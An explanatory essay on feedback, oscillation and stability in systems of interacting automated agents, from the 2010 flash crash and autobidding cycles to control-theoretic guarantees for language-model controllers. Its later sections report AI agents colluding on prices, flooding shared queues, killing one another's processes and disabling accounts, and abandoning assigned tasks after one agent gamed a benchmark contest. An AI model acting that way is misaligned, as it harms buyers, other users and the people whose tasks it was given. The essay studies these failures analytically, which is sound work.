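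Chaos can appear when adding programs to a machine first helps the programs there, for example because they can reuse one another's results, and then hurts them. Let machine 1's advantage be proportional to f(0.75 − f), where f is its share of the programs, so that the advantage is greatest at a share of 37.5% and zero at 75%. If the delay is long enough for nearly every program to reconsider before the reported share changes, that share determines the next one through a curve that rises and then falls, like the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x). In *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems*, Kephart, Hogg and Huberman (1989) found that the model settles into a steady division when delays are short, and that longer delays produce oscillation and then chaos.

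Uncertainty about which machine is better makes the system more stable because programs respond less sharply, but it also shifts the equilibrium. At a share of 75%, the two machines are equally good, so a program that reconsiders is equally likely to choose either one, and the share falls towards 50%.

Differences between programs also make the group more stable. In the example with five-second-old figures, all the programs had the same threshold, so they moved together. If their thresholds are instead spread evenly, so that some leave machine 1 at a load of 10% and others only at 90%, the share on machine 1 falls from 80% to 46% and then returns to 50%.

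In *Controlling Chaos in Distributed Systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman used rewards to create such variety. Their agents used different predictors to estimate the present load from old figures, and the more successful predictors gained users. In the 18-second swing, a program that used the figures from 18 seconds ago would estimate the present load exactly. But if every program switched to those figures, the delay would grow and the swing would change, so this predictor loses its advantage as it spreads. In Hogg and Huberman's simulations, the rewards produced a mix of predictors, and the chaotic fluctuations died out. Once the load is steady, though, all the predictors give the same answer and earn the same reward, so the rewards no longer maintain the mix.

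Improving each agent's predictions is a less reliable remedy. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman (1990), in *Collective Behavior of Predictive Agents*, tested two kinds of agent. Those that extrapolated past loads could not account for the effect of their own behaviour. Those that modelled the rest of the population did extremely well when their information about the other agents was accurate, but could do very badly when that information was even slightly wrong.

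### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the flash crash, the best-known failure of coupled trading programs. The figures below come from the report's summary, as edited by MarketWatch in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

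Investors were already nervous that day about European debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Outstanding buy orders for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to make a sale of that size, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

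High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-Minis and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Both markets fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

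The selling program used high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume was the same contracts being resold. This creates a feedback loop. If each contract the program sells changes hands h times within a minute, counting the first sale, the program sells 0.09h more contracts in the next minute in response. The loop gain exceeds 1 if h is above about 11.

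The program may not have followed its target closely, though. According to the report, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings, over 33% of total volume. If all of this happened in the four minutes to 2:44, total volume in those minutes was about 420,000 contracts, and the program's 9% target was about 38,000. But the program sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. It was therefore probably well below its target when prices were falling fast, and the volume loop was weaker than it would have been at 9%.

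For 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. They traded over 27,000, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-Mini dropped another 1.7%, and the buy orders waiting in its market shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. According to testimony by CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-Mini fell the last 12.75 points in about half a second, as several participants sold 1,100 contracts.

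That triggered an automatic five-second pause at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, even though the selling program that had helped push them down kept running until about 2:51. The program's effect therefore depended heavily on how the other traders responded. The timing suggests that the pause interrupted the feedback between them, but a single event can't show what would have happened without it.

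The crisis continued in the stock market. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically after the sharp price moves, and some firms withdrew from trading altogether. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids that were never meant to trade, and shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow had lost nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

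### What the high-frequency traders caused

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined the E-Mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. Over the four days, these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sell order for 75,000 contracts. Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, similarly said that the order needed buyers who would hold the contracts for more than a few seconds, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

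During the crash, the statistical relationship between traders' holdings and prices changed for the slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers, but not for the high-frequency traders. The market makers kept their purchased contracts until after the pause, while the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of theirs shortly before it.

The paper's conclusion changed between versions. According to the 2011 draft, high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but their responses to the selling made it worse. According to the 2014 draft, they did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The abstract of the published version reports only that their trading pattern stayed the same. These statements are compatible because a rule that is harmless in a calm market can add to the selling when prices fall. Agents can therefore help produce a runaway without changing their behaviour,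 as the two booksellers' programs did.

Other researchers disputed the large seller's role. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never submitted orders for immediate execution, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that about half of its orders were of that kind. The official account is not independent of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, since the regulators' staff based their narrative of the E-Mini crash partly on an early version of it.

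### Automated bidders that never settle

Online advertisers often use programs to bid for them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a buyer who wants to maximize value minus price should bid what the item is worth to them. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) study programs that instead try to win as much total value as they can without spending more than that total.

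Suppose truthful bids win two ads worth $8 in total for $7. A third ad is worth $7 and would cost $8. An ordinary buyer would leave it, but the program can take it, because all three are worth $15 and cost $15. It does so by raising all its bids by a sixth. In the model, each bidder multiplies its true values by a number m, which changes according to

dm/dt = value won − amount paid.

Bids therefore rise when the bidder has money to spare and fall when it overspends.

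Paes Leme and colleagues prove that with two bidders the multipliers always converge, provided that they stay bounded and each item is a tiny part of the total. The multipliers may not converge when there are three bidders. In one example, each ad has a strong bidder who values it at about 2 and a weaker one who values it at about 1 and sets the price. If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more and has to cut its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its bids, which makes bidder 1 pay more and cut its bids. In simulations, the three bidders cycled indefinitely.

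In larger rings, the behaviour depends on whether the number of bidders is odd or even. In an even ring, a rise in one bidder's multiplier travels around the ring and returns as a further rise, and the bidders settle into one of two patterns of alternating high and low multipliers. In an odd ring, the rise returns as a fall, and the bidders cycle. When the researchers linked three rings of three, the bids oscillated at two frequencies with no common period, so the pattern never repeated exactly. A follow-up, *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), concludes that such bidding can also sustain chaos.

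An advertiser might not notice if its bids never settle, because its average overspending still shrinks towards zero over time as long as the multipliers stay bounded.

The auction rule also affects whether bids settle. In a simulation of coupled rings, they settled when the price was a weighted average of the top two bids, with more than about 15% of the weight on the winner's own bid. If winners pay their own bids in full, the multipliers converge to 1 in every market. But scaling all bids by the same multiplier is not always the best strategy in such an auction, so real bidders might behave differently. The model also assumes perfect forecasts and an unchanging set of ads. It shows what the bidding rule can do, but not how often live auctions cycle.

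### Prices that settle too high

Pricing programs can have the opposite problem and settle reliably at prices that are bad for buyers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the standard demonstration. Two Q-learning programs selling similar products repeatedly chose from 15 prices, and each could see the previous round's prices. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

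The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. In a representative setting, their profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a round, the other did the same in response, and both returned to the high price over the next several rounds. The high prices were stable because a seller that undercut the other soon lost the benefit.

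The main objection is that training takes too long. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average, which is about 590 days at one price change a minute and more than 2,300 years at one a day. Sellers could train their programs in a simulation first, but they would have to simulate rivals whose programs they don't know.

The market was also artificial, with fixed demand and costs and sellers that all used the same algorithm. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined how the algorithm worked and found no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attribute high prices largely to programs that explore too little, which would make the prices a failure to learn rather than a learned agreement. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design,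 and Pricing* that prices fell close to the competitive level when the programs also estimated what their untried prices would have earned. Whether prices end up high therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the market.

Language models do not need the long training because they already have general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. The agents charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. When the prompt included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price. This sensitivity to the prompt makes it hard to predict the effect of a seller's own prompt. Demand in this market was also still calculated from a formula.

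Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted it. This is consistent with the programs' interaction raising prices, but the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software.

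Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test with three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

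The case without a private channel is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because sellers with identical costs and products should also charge identical prices, just above cost, under perfect competition. Identical prices suggest collusion only if they are well above that level, and Anthropic doesn't give the prices, the number of runs or the model. The agreements made in the private channel are much clearer evidence, since the agents wrote down what they were doing.

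### Agents that crowd the same choice

Copies of one model may make the same choice without influencing one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When each agent in a group had to create something impressive on its own, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

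Identical names for code are a nuisance, but identical choices of a server or a trade can overload it. Suppose each of N agents picks server 1 with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance of the server's load is then

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If 1,000 agents choose independently between two servers with equal probability, the load on each server averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. A correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices raises the standard deviation to about 159. Adding agents does little to reduce this variation as a share of the group. With a million agents, the standard deviation is 0.05% of the group if they choose independently, but still about 16% if the correlation is 0.1. The earlier result that chance matters less in larger groups therefore holds only if the agents' random choices are largely independent.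 Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity among agents, and the correlated failures it can cause, as a risk of networks of AI agents.

Agents can also respond to the congestion they cause in ways that make it worse. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agent that sends requests more often may get more of its jobs accepted, but if all the agents do this, their requests use up the capacity they are competing for.

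Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude. Even identical agents do not always make the same choices. In one case, 45 agents with the same prompt and a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws, and they learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw. But the projects offered plenty of places to look, so these agents had less reason to compete than those with the job queue.

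Agents given different instructions can still come into conflict over a shared resource. Anthropic ran three copies of a model on a shared machine and told each to convert the same program into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They killed one another's processes in automated loops and disabled one another's accounts. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

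In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losing agents then accepted its version. This ended the conflict, but two of the three agents had given up the task their users had set.

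## Designing for stability, and what the guarantees assume

Anthropic's agents reached their truces on the shared machine, though no one had designed the system to produce them. Control engineers try to prove before a system runs that it will settle, usually without solving its equations. Using a method Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, they look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the fixed point and positive everywhere else, and that falls with every update. If it keeps falling towards zero, the state must approach the fixed point.

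For the pair of agents with slopes 5 and 0.1, let x and y be their distances from the fixed point. After a simultaneous update, x becomes 5y and y becomes 0.1x. The weighted sum x² + 50y² then becomes 25y² + 0.5x², half its previous value. Because this sum halves in every round from every state, it is a Lyapunov function, and the pair must converge to the fixed point. The unweighted sum x² + y² is not a Lyapunov function because it can rise 25-fold in one round.

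Real systems also face disturbances from outside. *Input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations:

|x(t)| ≤ f(|x(0)|, t) + g(D).

Here D is the largest disturbance so far. The term f depends on the starting point and fades to zero over time, while g grows with D and is zero without disturbances. For example, suppose each round reduces a deviation to 80% of its size and then adds an error of at most 1. The starting deviation fades away, and the errors add up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which is 5.

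### A language model above a conventional controller

Du and Chan apply this idea to systems in which a language model chooses settings, such as a target or a limit, every few seconds or minutes. A conventional controller with proven stability then acts on them many times a second. The settings stay in force until the next successful call to the model. A slow reply acts as a delay, a failed call leaves the old settings in place, and a wrong answer acts as a disturbance. Engineers have methods for handling all three from work on controllers that communicate over unreliable networks.

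If the loop would be input-to-state stable with ideal settings, it stays within some distance of the fixed point with the model's settings. That distance grows with the size of the model's errors and the time between calls.

Timing matters even if every answer is correct. Suppose a model reads the level of a tank and sets a pump to remove half of the measured error per minute. If the next call comes after three minutes, the pump has removed 150% of the error, leaving an error half as large in the opposite direction. If that call fails and the next comes after six minutes, the remaining error is twice as large as the original, again in the opposite direction. When three-minute and six-minute gaps alternate, the error never settles to zero.

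One remedy is to call the model when the state has moved by a set amount instead of at fixed times. If the model is called once the level has moved by as much as the remaining error, the next call comes after one minute, and each call halves the error. This works only if the model can answer that quickly.

Some designs add a safety filter, a program that changes a command as little as possible to keep the system in a permitted region. In drone swarms, for instance, a language model proposes positions and a filter keeps the drones from colliding. Du and Chan consider this the only approach to multi-agent coordination that offers a real safety guarantee today. The filter doesn't guarantee that the drones settle, since they could circle forever at a safe distance.

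### When the error bound fails

The stability argument requires a bound on the model's error, but Du and Chan write that no such bound is available in general. A model can assign a wrong answer as high a probability as a right one, so engineers can't infer its error rate from its output probabilities.

Du and Chan's formulation requires only that large errors be rare, but a long run can still make at least one likely. If each call's error independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the assumed bound, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 calls will exceed it. Once that happens, a guarantee that depends on the largest disturbance so far no longer holds with the assumed bound.

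The error may also grow with the deviation. In the 80% example, suppose the error can be as large as 1 plus a tenth of the current deviation. The worst-case factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the limit on the deviation doubles to 10. If the error can instead be as large as 1 plus three tenths of the deviation, the factor is 1.1 and the deviation has no limit. This is the small-gain condition again, with the model's error as the second agent. Du and Chan note that training data for rare faults are hard to obtain, so a model could plausibly be least reliable when the system is furthest from normal.

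Errors that are correlated across agents add up, as the agents' choices of server did. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3 between any two errors, the typical total error is about 5.5 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A strict limit on each agent's error would still limit the total.

In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) studied networks of 100 open models answering questions from documents distributed among them, and reported that hallucinations spread to models that had previously been accurate. In such a network, one agent's error changes the next agent's input, so treating each error as an outside disturbance leaves out the feedback between agents.

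### One allowance for every kind of change

Eslami and Yu study an AI controller that can change itself while it runs. They prove that the system returns to its fixed point exponentially fast if

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂.

- The recovery rate γ is how fast the Lyapunov function falls, in proportion to its size, while the controller stays the same.
- The cost of adaptation is L₁ρ, where ρ is the fastest rate at which the controller's parameters change and L₁ is how strongly this affects the Lyapunov function.
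- The cost of redesign, such as revising an objective, is L₂η, with the same two parts.
- The cost of delay is βτ, where τ is the total delay from sensing, reasoning, calling tools and other steps, and β is the cost per unit of delay.
- The last two terms are the costs of switching between controllers and of rearranging the system's components. Each such change can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to ν. If changes come once every T on average, they add growth at a rate of (ln ν)/T.

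The pair with slopes 5 and 0.1 shows how frequent switching can cause instability. If the agents swap slopes, the function that halves every round becomes 50x² + y², which can be up to 50 times as large as the old one. Six halvings divide it by 64, which more than offsets that increase, so swaps at least six rounds apart are safe. If the agents swap every five rounds, the pair diverges. But two rounds under either arrangement exactly halve both disturbances, so swapping every two rounds is safe, and a minimum gap of this kind is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary.

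The next example uses invented numbers. A controller has a recovery rate of 0.60 per minute, and any switch or rearrangement can double its Lyapunov function. Three teams each propose one change. The first doubles the speed of adaptation, the second adds a reasoning step that doubles the delay, and the third lets the system switch controllers every 5 minutes instead of every 10.

| Cost per minute | Before | After all three changes |
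|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Redesign | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Delay | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Switching controllers | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Rearranging components | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The total stays below 0.60 with any one or two of the changes but exceeds it with all three. The system might still settle, but the guarantee no longer covers it, and no team would find this out by checking only its own change. Eslami and Yu point out that in a system with several agents, different agents may control different terms, so none can verify the condition alone. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor, though their theorem covers only one agent.

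The simulations support the condition less firmly than Eslami and Yu suggest. With switching alone, the theory guarantees stability if switches are more than 1.30 seconds apart on average. The simulated boundary is near 1.2 seconds in the text, which is consistent with the theory, but near 1.35 in a figure caption, which would mean that some systems were unstable despite the guarantee. The test of all the mechanisms together compares one stable case with one unstable case. In the unstable case, the destabilizing effect was 2.8 from adaptation alone and 1.97 from switching alone, both above the recovery rate of 0.609. The test therefore doesn't show that individually safe changes can fail in combination. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that the constants in the condition may be hard to establish for a language model.

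### Agents that choose whom to consult

When agents choose their own sources, their influence becomes part of the system's state. Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026) prove a convergence theorem in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* for networks with two types of agent, such as large and small models. Each round adds the same total weight to the links between agents. For each type, the researchers track the share of all accumulated weight that its agents have received as readers and the share they have supplied as sources.

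Let θ be one of these shares, and let μ(θ) be the type's expected share of the next round's weight. After k rounds, the new weight is only 1/(k + 1) of the total, so chance matters less and less. The theorem assumes that any change in θ changes μ(θ) by at most L times as much, for some constant L below 1. The shares then converge with probability 1 to the same values from every starting point. The proof uses the squared distance from those values as a Lyapunov function for the average motion.

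If μ(θ) = 0.2 + 0.5θ, for example, the share converges to 40%. A type that starts with 90% receives 65% of the new weight on average, so its share falls, but slowly, because the old weight never disappears. Halving the expected gap between the share and 40% requires four times as many rounds as have already passed. For a rule with L = 0.9, it requires about 1,000 times as many. An early advantage could therefore outlast any practical experiment, even though the theorem guarantees that it will disappear.

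If each type's expected share of new weight equals its present share, L is 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, the share still settles, but at a value that depends on chance events in the early rounds. The condition L < 1 therefore excludes the purest form of preferential attachment, in which agents attract new links in proportion to their prominence.

The theorem also assumes that the expected new weight depends only on the current shares. This is a strong assumption for language models, because two groups with equal shares may have read very different messages.

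Convergence doesn't guarantee that influence is equal or that it goes to the agents that should have it. If one type ends up with 50% of the weight received but only 30% of the weight supplied, it supplies 0.6 units for each unit it receives, while the other type supplies 1.4. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call such a gap a glass-ceiling effect if it is large enough, it lasts, and the first type is at least as capable as the other.

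Their paper reports no experiment with interacting models, but Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) do in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. They found lasting differences in prominence among agents, and the size and direction of these differences depended on the models, prompts and task. Increasing preferential attachment improved the group's performance when stronger agents became central, and reducing it helped when weaker agents did. The theorem allows lasting differences, but Pólya's urn would also produce them. A more direct test would start identical groups with different shares and check whether they approach the same values.

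Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a companion result for large groups, using a model based on the one from Jain and colleagues. The shares of correct, uncertain and wrong answers converge to a single equilibrium if each kind of answer always has a probability of at least ε of coming next and the group's influence on those probabilities is below 3ε. These conditions allow very little conformity. If ε is 5%, moving a tenth of the group from correct to wrong answers must shift an agent's probabilities by less than 1.5 percentage points. By comparison, in the magnet equation with a majority force of 1.2, moving a tenth of an evenly split group shifts the probability of the next choice by about 12 percentage points.

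The equilibrium can also be inaccurate. Leaving uncertain answers aside, suppose an update corrects a wrong answer 10% of the time and makes a correct answer wrong 15% of the time. The group then settles with 40% of its answers correct, even if it started with 90%.

### Measures for running systems

Operators can also limit or interrupt the interaction without a complete model of the agents. The evidence for these measures ranges from proofs about idealised agents to single events. A dash in the table marks a gap in the evidence.

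| Measure | Proved | Simulated or tested in experiments | Observed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller updates | Cournot's firms; Eslami and Yu's theorem | People in Cournot markets damped their own responses | — |
| Minimum time between switches | Eslami and Yu's theorem | Eslami and Yu's simulation of two controllers | — |
| Staggered updates | Cournot's firms and other potential games | No clear effect in markets with human players | — |
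| Fewer agents | Cournot's firms | Learning in random games | — |
| Pause | — | — | Five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash |
| Return to an earlier version | — | Language models kept a majority after the agents that caused it had gone | — |
| Stopping rule | — | — | Single cases in a two-week trial of AI agents |

Moving only part of the way to a target prevents overshooting but not runaway growth. A fixed cap on each change at least slows the growth. If neither bookseller could have raised its price by more than $5 a round, bordeebook's price would have risen from $100 to $360 in 52 rounds instead of passing $23 million. The cap would also delay justified changes, so a book whose value doubled from $100 to $200 would take 20 rounds to reach its new price.

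Limiting the number of agents reduces their combined response, but it gives chance more influence over the outcome, as in the naming game. An operator can limit only its own agents, but the strength of the coupling depends on everyone who responds to the same price or queue.

Staggered updates keep agents from all correcting the same error at once. But they can destabilise a group with mixed influences, as in the earlier example of three agents whose outputs grew only when they took turns. They also add delay. If 100 agents take turns updating, one per minute, each corrects its output only every 100 minutes.

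A pause interrupts the feedback loop but doesn't change its gain. If the booksellers had stopped for a week and then resumed with the same rules, their prices would have kept climbing at the same rate. A pause helps if something changes in the meantime, such as new buyers arriving or a person correcting the rule. In the flash crash, the exchange's pause may have helped, while firms' own pauses removed buyers from the stock market.

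A pause can also stop the correction while the errors continue. Suppose that each minute an error grows by 10% and a verifier then removes 30% of it. If only the verifier pauses for ten minutes, the error grows to 2.6 times its size, and the verifier needs about four minutes to bring it back down. An operator should therefore stop the source of the errors before stopping the verifier.

Rolling back to an earlier version restores the agents' rules or parameters, but not necessarily the state of the group, because a majority opinion can persist after the agents that created it are gone. An operator may also have to reset the agents' opinions, messages or prices, and may not control all of these.

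Returning to an earlier version is also a switch, so doing it too often can cause instability, as with the pair that swaps slopes. Separate thresholds for switching in each direction help prevent this, and Eslami and Yu prove that they guarantee a minimum time between switches. For example, if a performance score can move by at most 0.1 a minute, and the system switches one way at 0.2 and back at −0.2, the switches are at least four minutes apart. However, a faulty version may keep running until the score reaches the threshold.

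Stopping rules limit how long an exchange can run, and the two agents that talked for at least nine days had none. But when the exchange stops can also determine the answer. If two agents keep adjusting a number towards different targets, for example, the final answer depends on which agent adjusted it last.
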